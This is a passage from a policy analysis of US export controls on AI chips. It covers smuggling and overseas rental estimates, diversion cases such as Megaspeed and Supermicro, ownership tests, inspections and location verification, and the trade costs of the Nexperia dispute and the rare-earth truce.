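| ChinaTalk | Smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Rented abroad, early 2026 | 1.03 million H100-equivalents | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
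| King | Rented abroad, 2026 | Near 670,000 H100-equivalents | 670,000 to 9 million |

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard, which cites Nikkei Asia. That is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's figures, by which the share is already 37 percent. The Institute for Progress may expect the rest of China's supply to grow faster than remote access, but Business Standard doesn't report its method.

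By ChinaTalk's numbers, Chinese companies rented more than twice as much computing power as smugglers brought them. Most lawyers considered the rentals legal until November 2026, so even a perfect check of who owned each chip buyer would not have stopped them.

### Megaspeed in Singapore

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch quotes. The shipments contained at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the other 50,000 or so may have been in storage, in transit or sold lawfully, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

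The Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that they were investigating Megaspeed but announced no charges, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) notes that there has been no public finding that the company broke the rules. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of a Chinese video game developer. According to the Thai news site Thairath, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, who became its managing director in 2023. That November, her company sold Megaspeed to a shell company owned by a Singaporean, who is now chief executive. HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations* identifies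 the shell company as Swiftdata, which was one month old and shared Megaspeed's office address.

BIS's headquarters and parent test took effect that November, the same month Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner program. The timing may be a coincidence. A supplier applying the test to Megaspeed would have found a Singapore company whose parent was also a Singapore company, owned by a Singaporean.

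A supplier checking for control would have had more evidence than one checking only ownership percentages. Megaspeed had belonged to a Chinese group less than a year earlier, and a new shell company had just bought it. In 2024 Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million to about $3 billion. The Citizen's *Spies and silicon chips* reports that in the same year a Malaysian subsidiary pledged assets to a Singapore company that corporate records link to Alibaba. Such a pledge can give a creditor considerable influence without changing ownership percentages. None of this proves that anyone in China directed Megaspeed.

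The register also did not reliably show who ran the company. It shows that Huang stopped being a director in November 2023, but Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Singapore's home ministry barred her from the country in February 2026 for giving inaccurate information to "downplay her role in Megaspeed." Singapore has not charged her.

Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that Megaspeed rented computing power to Alibaba legally and also sent some servers to a company in Shanghai illegally, according to Hindustan Times' *The Alice Huang associate accused of funneling Nvidia chips to China*. If both claims are true, Megaspeed was both a real cloud company and a smuggling front, which is the second of the two routes in the CNAS model. By September 2026, C4ADS had studied the corporate records and could say only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, and a distributor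 with a week to approve an order would not have learned more.

### Servers in Thailand and Indonesia

Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, citing the White House, told Hindustan Times that the Beijing AI developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. Neither he nor the White House appears to have said who owned the servers. Without the owner's name, nobody can apply an ownership test to the buyer, but the headquarters of the tenant, Moonshot, are easy to look up.

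In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought the servers, and the arrangement appeared to be legal. The INF Tech cluster is one of the few for which ChinaTalk had a confirmed chip count. The chips have roughly 36,000 TPP each, or about 83 million TPP in total, which is seven times the threshold at which the remote access rule now requires a license.

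Indosat is a real buyer with no clear parent. When it took its present form in 2022, its majority shareholder was a joint venture split evenly between Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong, which BIS treats as part of China. Whether Indosat had an ultimate parent in a restricted country depends on the same undefined term as in the invented Frankfurt venture. Neither Ooredoo nor CK Hutchison has an obvious connection to INF Tech, so if the test had flagged Indosat, it would have been for a reason unrelated to who used the chips.

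Renting on this scale is common. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. That is about 540 million TPP, or 45 times the new threshold. In May 2026, Carnegie described such arrangements as legal.

### Hao Global, Supermicro servers and the Singapore fraud cases

Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The owner is an American citizen (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Prosecutors say more than $50 million came from China by wire transfer. A chip supplier, unlike a bank, couldn't see those transfers.

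No ownership rule would have prevented those purchases. A sale to a Texas company for delivery in Texas isn't an export, and Hao Global had an American headquarters and an American owner. If the November 2026 rules had been in force, the company could apparently have ordered servers for Johor without a license, as long as its supplier filed the monthly report.

Prosecutors have also charged the chief executive of a Virginia company that belongs to a Beijing IT group. They allege that he helped arrange inspections of chips for a Hong Kong logistics company. The public documents contain neither a denial nor an admission from him, and he is presumed innocent. As with Hao Global, the headquarters and parent test wouldn't apply to deliveries inside the United States.

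In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by the American manufacturer Supermicro. The department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, which it calls "Company-1," bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent large numbers of them to China. The department has not publicly identified Company-1 or its owners. One defendant was a co-founder and director of Supermicro, which is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

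According to the indictment, as summarized in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew. They put shipments on hold and began audits, but two of the defendants had the holds lifted. Prosecutors say Company-1 used false leases to appear to have enough data center space. A supplier could have checked whether the space existed, regardless of who owned the company.

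Singapore's cases are about false statements to suppliers, because Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls. The Singapore Police Force (2026) allege that, starting in November 2023, three people linked to the Aperia Group falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of some servers. In a separate case, prosecutors say that a Chinese national claimed servers were for his local company, Luxuriate Your Life, but shipped them to Malaysia and then elsewhere. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2025) says that investigation began with a tip-off.

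In a second case involving Supermicro servers, prosecutors allege that three people tried to send the servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that its checks had worked and that the group received no GPUs from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but known cases probably undercount successful checks, since these rarely become news.

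### What each ownership test would have flagged

The table applies four tests to these buyers, using what a diligent supplier could have known when it sold the chips. A "yes" means the supplier would have needed a license or had good reason to ask questions before selling. The control test counts contracts, loans and shared managers as well as shares. On the American ownership test, a "yes" means the buyer would not have qualified for an exemption.

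| Buyer | Parent in a restricted country? | Half owned by listed parties? | Signs of Chinese control? | Not American? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, from November 2023 | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Owner of Moonshot's servers in Thailand | Owner not public | Owner not public | Owner not public | Yes, unless an American company owned them |
| Indosat, host of INF Tech's cluster | Unclear | No | Possibly, but probably irrelevant | Yes |
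| Hao Global | No | No | No | No |
| "Company-1" (alleged) | Owner not public | Owner not public | Owner not public | Almost certainly |
| Luxuriate Your Life (alleged) | No, if its owner held it personally | No | Unclear, since its owner lived in Singapore | Yes |

The 50 percent test doesn't clearly flag any of these buyers. It depends on BIS having listed an owner, and BIS had not listed Megaspeed. Lawmakers have criticized the department for that omission. Listing Megaspeed would have stopped direct sales to it, but not to its owner. If the Affiliates Rule returns, listing Megaspeed would also stop direct sales to its Indonesian subsidiary.

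The American-ownership test seems to do best, but only because it flags every foreign buyer, so it doesn't distinguish Company-1 from a Malaysian hospital. Its value depends on how BIS handles the license applications. Company-1 might have struggled to show BIS where it planned to install $2.5 billion worth of servers. The test also fails to flag Hao Global, the one buyer in the table whose guilt is not in dispute.

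These cases can't show how many sales the parent test prevented. If a Shanghai company's Singapore branch asked for H100s in 2024 and the supplier refused, nobody would have charged anyone or written a story about it. The table lists only buyers who got through, so it makes the parent test look weaker than it is.

However, a test of the customer's parent would have flagged the tenants, because Moonshot, INF Tech and Tencent are all plainly Chinese. That is encouraging for the remote access rule, but those companies had no reason to hide while renting was legal. A Chinese tenant that now needs a license might rent through a contractor in Tokyo or a newly formed company in Singapore, and the operator would face the same problem that suppliers had with Megaspeed.

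### What happened after the 2023 parent test

If the parent test blocked one route, Chinese companies should have moved to others, and much of the evidence fits. The Singapore charges against the Aperia Group cover conduct from the month the test took effect, and Megaspeed changed owners that month. Renting chips also became a large business. Under the 2023 test, Tencent's Japanese subsidiary would have needed a license to buy 15,000 B200s, but Tencent could rent them without one.

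Smuggling also grew. CNAS thought in late 2023 that the volume was still fairly low. Epoch's median estimates of smuggled compute are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025.

But along with the parent test, the October 2023 package banned the A800 and H800, slightly weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for China. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese buyers had legally received about 155,000 H100-equivalents of these chips in the previous year, almost exactly Epoch's estimate of smuggling in 2024. The match may be accidental, but losing those chips could have created enough demand to explain the smuggling even without the parent test. In April 2025 BIS also restricted the H20, another chip made for China, and the Financial Times found that over $1 billion of chips were smuggled in the next three months.

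Nobody appears to have published how many chips Chinese companies bought through foreign subsidiaries before the test. Without that baseline, it is impossible to tell how much of the later renting replaced direct purchases and how much was new demand from an industry that was growing anyway.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, Business Standard reports. BIS has never allowed exports of these chips to China. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could do large training runs on rented chips abroad, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that they can, as does a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Fortune (2025), that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data.

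This evidence doesn't show that the controls as a whole failed. King calculates that China's companies will own less than 5 percent as much AI computing power as American ones in 2026. Restrictions on chipmaking tools and on direct sales to China probably explain most of that gap. The parent test supports those restrictions by making it harder to buy chips through a subsidiary, but how much it contributes is unknown.

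### Why the newer rules have no track record

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks in late 2025. At Epoch's estimated rate for that year, smugglers would have moved about 32,000 chips in six weeks, with a range of 13,000 to 87,000. Even if the rule had halved smuggling, the drop would have been much smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate. Epoch's quarterly figures can't show a change in a particular month either, because Epoch built them by dividing up annual estimates.

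The circumstances also made the rule's effect hard to measure. Buyers often order servers months before delivery, and BIS's temporary license covered many of the affected companies. A drop in shipments to a listed company's subsidiary could have happened because the buyer decided to wait. Any effect on AI chips would probably be small anyway, because the rule overlaps with the parent test.

The remote access rule had been in effect for 16 days by early December 2026. Existing operators have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, so their Chinese customers can keep renting for now. According to Carnegie, many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have five- to seven-year contracts. The first visible effects will probably appear in new orders, when suppliers start asking data centers about their tenants.

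A fall in reported rentals wouldn't prove that rentals had fallen, because the rule gives people a reason to stop reporting them. Until November, a Chinese company could announce a cluster in Malaysia or publish a tender for cloud services. ChinaTalk's estimate relied on such documents, so it could shrink even if the rentals continued.

### Inspections and chip counts

An inspector doesn't need to know who owns a data center to check whether it holds, for example, the 2,000 H100s it is supposed to have. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, according to The Legal 500. The agencies have not said what they found.

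The inspector can check a sample instead of every chip. If 500 of the 2,000 are missing and the inspector looks for 10 picked at random by serial number, the chance that all 10 are present is about 6 percent (0.75 to the 10th power). But a fake can carry a real serial number. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later set some out for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector can guard against this by choosing the sample on the day and asking to see the machines run.

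Inspections also show only where the chips are on the day of the visit. According to Epoch, a broker's order of 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that they were installed properly. Epoch still counts the order among the chips that reached China.

A count is more useful when someone can compare it with a separate record. The strongest public evidence about Megaspeed is the gap between the 136,000 GPUs in import records and the 86,000 that Nvidia could account for, and finding it required no knowledge of the company's owners. Indonesian police made the same kind of comparison in early 2026, when the FBI asked for help tracing Megaspeed's chips. They found server racks but no GPUs, according to an unnamed official quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official said investigators believed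 much of the hardware had gone on to China.

Officials could also compare a data center's electricity use with its chip imports. A data center with 10,000 working H100s needs roughly 14 megawatts, while a warehouse of replicas needs almost none. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, The Vanguard (2026) reports. Officials could send inspectors to sites with a large mismatch, though a new data center that hasn't yet switched on its servers would also look suspicious.

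These checks need staff, and the countries involved have to cooperate. BIS had a total budget of $191 million in 2025. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double what BIS spent on export enforcement in a year. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in April 2026 that the United States had not approached Singapore to share information about Singaporean involvement in the Supermicro case (*Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026).

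### Location verification

CNAS recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip isn't in China, and BIS could require that proof as a condition of a license. In one method, a trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer times the reply.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must therefore be within 300 kilometers of it, since the signal has to go there and back. A chip in Johor could easily reply in that time. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and a smuggler could not make it arrive any sooner, only later.

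A late reply doesn't prove smuggling, because a poor network connection can also cause a delay, and a chip that stops replying may be broken or switched off. The method also depends on each chip's key staying secret. If someone copied the key from a chip in Johor, a computer there could keep answering after the chip was moved to Shenzhen. Regulators would still get a list of missing serial numbers within days, and could ask the registered owner to produce the hardware.

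The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location verification for exported AI chips and require sellers to tell BIS if they learned of diversion. It doesn't appear to have become law. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that could show a chip's location. G42's proposed monitoring system would also verify location.

Nobody appears to have published results from a trial of location verification on a large number of chips. A useful trial would report how often chips in the right place failed the test, how many stopped responding, and whether a team hired to defeat the system succeeded. Until such results are published, the case for location verification is based on physics and engineering rather than experience.

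Location checks also wouldn't help with rental. The servers that Moonshot used in Thailand were where they were supposed to be, so they would have passed every location check, including a physical count. Location checks are suited to cases like Company-1, whose alleged fraud was about where the servers went, while rental cases like Moonshot call for checks on customers. BIS needs both, and checking the buyer's shareholders is a poor substitute for either.

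### Data that would measure an effect

To learn whether an ownership rule reduces diversion, BIS would need to know how much diversion occurred before and after the rule took effect. The most useful addition would be a register of exported chips by serial number, recording the buyer, its parent and the site. The monthly reports on American buyers omit serial numbers. With serial numbers, BIS could check whether an ownership test would have flagged the first buyer of a smuggled server.

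Random audits would help measure the detection rate, the largest gap in the smuggling estimates. Investigators now mostly visit sites they already suspect. If BIS also checked 200 foreign data centers chosen at random and found missing chips at six, it could estimate that about 3 percent of all sites were missing chips, with a margin of error of a few points. Comparing that figure with the cases investigators already knew about would show how many they had overlooked.

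Prices in China are a quicker indicator. Epoch reports that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a new rule made smuggling harder, that premium should rise. But the premium also depends on what buyers can get legally, so analysts would have to account for changes in the supply of H20s, H200s and Chinese chips.

Researchers could also compare AI chip imports in the five countries that now need licenses with those in similar countries that don't, using an explorer Epoch AI launched in October 2026 that estimates each country's imports from customs records. But smugglers may switch to routes through other countries. C4ADS found diverted shipments that had gone through India, which is not among the five. If chips simply went through India instead of Malaysia, Malaysia's imports would fall and India's would rise by the same amount. Comparing the two countries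 would then suggest an effect twice as large as the actual drop in Malaysia's imports, even though no fewer chips reached China. Adding up imports across the whole region would help to detect this.

If the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, researchers could also compare companies in which listed parties hold just over the rule's 50 percent threshold with those in which they hold just under it. The two groups should be similar in other respects, so any difference in their chip purchases would probably be due to the rule. The comparison would need to use shareholdings from before September 2025, because some owners may have sold shares since then to get below the threshold.

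For rented computing, BIS could ask operators to report their total TPP for customers from restricted countries, including amounts below the 12 million threshold. Otherwise it won't be able to tell whether Chinese companies stopped renting or split their rentals among smaller suppliers. It should start collecting the figures before February 17, the deadline for existing operators, because it can't record a baseline after that.

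## What ownership rules cost in trade, investment and alliances

Nobody has measured how much diversion ownership rules prevent, but some of the harm they cause is documented, most clearly in autumn 2025. Within two weeks, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, the Dutch government intervened at a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China announced broad controls on rare earths. Carmakers ran short of chips, and BIS suspended its rule as part of a trade truce, though the rule had caused only some of the disruption.

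### A Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner

Nexperia, which has its head office in Nijmegen, makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips for cars and household electronics, not AI chips. It ships more than 110 billion products a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). Its factories in Germany and Britain make silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. One Chinese plant accounts for roughly 70 percent of its output, according to a letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025).

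Chinese investors bought Nexperia in 2017, and Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, took a majority stake in 2019. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025), the Dutch economics minister's timeline for parliament, reports that Britain forced the sale of a wafer factory in Wales and Germany excluded Nexperia from subsidy programs, both over the company's ownership.

In late 2023 Nexperia asked the Dutch ministry how it could ease security concerns. Its European managers wanted an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing, according to DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, called the plans "unacceptable."

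BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Its subsidiary Nexperia was a legally distinct company, so suppliers could still sell to it, but by June 2025 the American and Dutch governments were discussing restrictions that would cover Nexperia too. The Dutch ministry warned Nexperia of a "significant negative impact" on its business. On June 12 American officials told Dutch officials that it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced."

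### The sequence of events in autumn 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 18 | The Dutch ministry hears that Zhang is moving Nexperia's money and technology to a company he controls |
| September 25 | Karremans decides in principle to intervene |
| September 29 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule |
| September 30 | Karremans takes power to block harmful decisions at Nexperia |
| October 2 | An Amsterdam court provisionally suspends Zhang, at the request of other Nexperia executives |
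| October 4 | China restricts exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants |
| October 9 | China announces new controls on rare earths |
| November 1 | The White House publishes the terms of a truce with China |
| November 10 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule |
| November 19 | Karremans suspends his order |

Karremans used a 1952 emergency law that no minister had invoked before. His order let normal production continue. The shortage began with Beijing's response on October 4, which Nexperia described as a ban on exports of certain products. Karremans told parliament that it was a license requirement, but long waits and uncertainty over the licenses still caused shortages and stopped production at some companies, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025).

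On October 9 Nexperia warned carmakers that it could no longer fully guarantee deliveries. VDA (2025), the German car industry's association, said production might soon stop. Agence Europe's *ACEA warns of disruption in automotive sector following Dutch takeover of Nexperia* (2025) reports a late-October survey in which some European carmakers expected "imminent assembly line stoppages." These were forecasts, and both associations wanted governments to act quickly. The House Democrats' letter lists actual production pauses at Honda and at the parts makers ZF Friedrichshafen and Bosch.

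Honda published the most useful figures. Its chief financial officer said the shortage would cut North American shipments by 110,000 vehicles, according to WardsAuto. *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (Jiji Press, 2025) puts the cost at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion. That is around $9,000 per lost vehicle, which is believable given that Honda already had the factory and staff to build them. In February 2026 Honda left its full-year forecast unchanged at 3.34 million vehicles, so the lost volume apparently didn't grow. The industry's total loss must have been larger, but nobody appears to have published a reliable figure.

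### How much of the shortage the Affiliates Rule caused

The rule applied to Nexperia because Wingtech owned all of it. But BIS had issued a temporary license for affiliates in allied countries. Nexperia described this as a 60-day grace period, and it could apparently keep buying American goods throughout the shortage. Customers lacked chips because of China's controls on exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants.

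Karremans denies that the rule prompted his order. In his answers to parliamentary questions (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*), he said that American authorities played no role in the decision and that he acted because Zhang was moving capacity and knowledge to a factory that Zhang personally owned. Van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, points out that the order came one day after the American rule, and that Zhang had resisted changes that would have shielded the company from it.

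Karremans's timeline partly supports him, because he decided in principle four days before BIS published the rule. But the Dutch government had known since June that something like it was coming, so the order of events in September can't settle the matter. A court ruling from February 2026 is better evidence. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes indications that Zhang changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" without consulting colleagues. He also stopped honoring agreements with the ministry and reduced the European managers' powers.

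If the court's suspicion is right, the expected rule helped bring about the conduct that led to the Dutch order, which helped provoke the Chinese controls. Zhang also had motives unrelated to American policy. According to DutchNews, court documents show that he told Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed. A confrontation might have happened without the rule, but the rule probably hastened or worsened it, so it deserves part of the blame for Honda's $1 billion.

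The shortage eased after the truce, but the company is still split. Its Chinese units stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that Wingtech obtained the freeze in August and that it covers Nexperia's shares in those units until 2029. Nexperia has since sued Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands, and Wingtech says the suit is for $2 billion.

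Court-appointed managers have proposed that Wingtech keep Nexperia's Chinese business and accept a minority stake in the rest, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. The Dutch part would then probably be outside the Affiliates Rule, much as Nexperia's European managers had wanted. Wingtech rejected the proposal and called the managers' conduct "in essence" an expropriation. The Amsterdam court says Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and has lost its voting majority only temporarily.

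The dispute may also discourage investment. When members of parliament asked Karremans whether he had made the Netherlands less attractive to foreign companies, he said that he had protected the country in the long run and was highly unlikely to use the law again. A Chinese investor considering a European chipmaker would probably still be wary. Some governments would see that as a benefit, but anyone writing an ownership rule should expect it.

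### Rare earths and the truce

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply. China's October 9 controls copied two features of American controls. The Chinese controls would have covered some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China would also generally have refused licenses to companies on its control lists and to subsidiaries in which those companies held 50 percent or more.

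If Beijing had listed an American defense company that owned half of a factory making motors for hospital scanners, the Chinese rule would have made it hard for the factory to get magnets, just as the American rule would have made it hard for a half-owned subsidiary of a listed Chinese company to get American parts. BIS adopted a 50 percent threshold that exporters already knew from Treasury's sanctions, and its familiarity also made it easy for another government to copy.

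China's commerce ministry said that several American measures, including the Affiliates Rule, had damaged the atmosphere after trade talks in September. But officials probably needed more than ten days to draft controls this detailed, and China had already restricted rare earth exports in April 2025, during an earlier tariff dispute, so the rule probably affected the timing of the new controls more than their content.

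Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea at the end of October. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls. According to Squire Patton Boggs, China also promised general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite going to American users and their suppliers, which effectively removed some controls dating from 2023. The two governments also made concessions on tariffs and farm goods, so nobody can say exactly what suspending the rule was worth. Beijing evidently valued the suspension, even though the rule had barely begun to affect trade.

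This makes the rule useful in negotiations but harder to take seriously as a security measure. If the subsidiaries of listed companies were too dangerous to supply in October 2025, they were as dangerous in November. Squire Patton Boggs expects the rule to remain a negotiating instrument, and BIS has since extended the suspension only to January 10, 2027. Exporters have to keep paying for ownership checks that they may or may not need. (Beijing's suspension was also due to run for about a year, so a buyer of rare earths should check its current status.)

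The truce did not suspend the headquarters and parent test, which is the main ownership rule for AI chips. But Beijing now has some reason to think it could use rare earths to win concessions on that test too.

### The industry's evidence on compliance and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, asked BIS to delay and revise the Affiliates Rule. Its members lose money when they lose customers, so it has an interest in making the costs look high, but it gave no estimate of lost sales. The nearest figure in its comments is for members' license applications "worth billions of dollars" that were awaiting review. These are delayed sales, and some of the backlog predates the rule.

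The association said that companies selling ownership data use different sources and can disagree about whether a rule covers a given customer. It doubted that existing screening tools could add up the stakes of several listed owners. It also warned that investigating whether a customer is a military user might count as espionage in some countries, which could put an exporter's local employees at risk of arrest.

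The amount of screening work depends heavily on how many customers an exporter has. Suppose a parts distributor has 20,000 customers and 1 percent need a manual check that takes three hours. Each round of screening would take 600 hours, and quarterly rounds would take 2,400 hours a year, more than one full-time job. A server maker with 50 customers for AI chips could check all of them by hand in 150 hours. Thea Kendler, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Axios she worried mainly about small and medium-sized companies (*How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*).

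The association's main economic argument is that foreign competitors will replace American suppliers. Allied governments have no equivalent of the Entity List, and the rule mostly adds restrictions on ordinary goods that buyers can get elsewhere. A Malaysian factory might replace an American power chip with a Japanese one to avoid checking who owns its customers. This is plausible for cheap parts but much less plausible for AI chips, because American companies design the leading ones and the foreign direct product rule also covers most of their foreign rivals.

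The association wanted BIS to apply the 50 percent rule only to listed companies that had been caught, or were likely to be caught, diverting goods to their affiliates. That would cut costs, but BIS would again have to gather evidence against one company at a time. Limiting the rule to AI chips and the equipment for making them would be simpler. The rule would keep most of its value against chip diversion, and a company like Nexperia could still buy ordinary American parts.

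In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic voluntarily stopped selling its services to companies more than half owned by Chinese parents, wherever those companies operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The policy covers access to AI models rather than chips, but it is one of the few cases in which a seller has estimated how much revenue an ownership rule would cost it.

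### Selling access for investment

In March 2026, Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported that American officials were considering a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that would have depended on the size of the order.

| Size of the installation | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | No license if the seller monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that prevents clustering |
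| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

Measured by total processing performance, 200,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips equal about 680,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. Officials therefore had good reason to look closely at orders of this size. But as Reuters describes the draft, a buyer could have invested instead of giving security guarantees. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) says the buyer would have had to do both, so the draft may have been stricter than Reuters's account suggests.

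Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent on the day news of the draft rule broke, and a White House official told Axios that the document did not reflect the president's position. By March 13, about a week after the draft became public, the White House budget office listed the rule as withdrawn. The Commerce Department had meanwhile said it wanted to formalize the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States.

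The Emirati deal is therefore the best guide to how such terms work. Under a framework from May 2025, the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those it was building at home. According to a Crowell & Moring note in Mondaq (2026), BIS's approval of Emirati buyers is subject to the UAE's "reaffirmed commitment" to these matching investments. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would average $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the country's annual economic output, so the final total may well be lower or include investments Emirati funds would have made anyway.

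### Whether investment terms reduce diversion

BIS cannot learn who rents chips in Abu Dhabi from an Emirati stake in a Texas data center. The strongest argument that such investment discourages diversion is that American courts can reach a buyer's billions of dollars in US assets, and the government could threaten those assets if chips went missing. But the investor might be a state fund while a different company owns the chips, and no published term makes the investor forfeit anything because of diversion.

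BIS could create that link with a deposit that the buyer loses for each chip it can't account for. A financial condition like this works only if someone also inspects the chips. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a dishonest buyer can make a profit of 50 to 100 percent of that price. If investigators catch one diverted chip in four, which is Epoch's central guess at the detection rate, the deposit would have to be two to four times the price of the chip to make smuggling unprofitable. If a reliable count caught every missing chip, a deposit of 50 to 100 percent of the price would be enough.

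Investment terms could weaken enforcement. If BIS found 3,000 chips missing from a site in Abu Dhabi, punishing the owner might put the promised investment at risk, so trade officials would have a reason to object. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft could help against diversion to China. But he suspected, because of its worldwide reach, that the administration wanted to use it as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security."

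Matching investments also serve to keep a large share of computing power in the United States, where a foreign government can't seize it. The AI Diffusion Rule limited how much of their computing power American companies could put abroad for a similar reason. That goal is reasonable, but an official who wants to reduce smuggling should pay for inspectors first.

### Objections from allies

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed ten European Union member states in its favored tier and the other 17 outside it. The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule, saying it was in America's interest for the EU to buy AI chips without limits. Polish officials also protested. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but under the rule a company based in Warsaw could have needed an American license to bring in chips from Munich.

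When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it said the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations with "dozens of countries" by giving them second-tier status. BIS had a political reason to criticize the previous administration's work, but the tiers clearly caused offense. The March 2026 draft would have avoided this problem by requiring licenses for close allies too, but that would have created a larger problem.

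The November 2026 rule again treats some friendly countries worse than others. Israel has many chip designers and is in Country Group D:4, so a designer there without BIS approval can no longer use a transistor count to show that its chip is harmless. If a Tel Aviv company designs a processor for car cameras and has it made on an advanced production line in Taiwan, the foundry needs a license to ship the processor. The company can ask BIS for approval, but a competitor in Munich can still rely on a transistor count.

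The UAE left Group D:4 in July 2026, so a chip designer in Abu Dhabi now apparently faces fewer obstacles than one in Tel Aviv. BIS can give reasons for each decision, such as the UAE's support in the war with Iran, but an Israeli official would struggle to explain the two together as a judgment about diversion risk.

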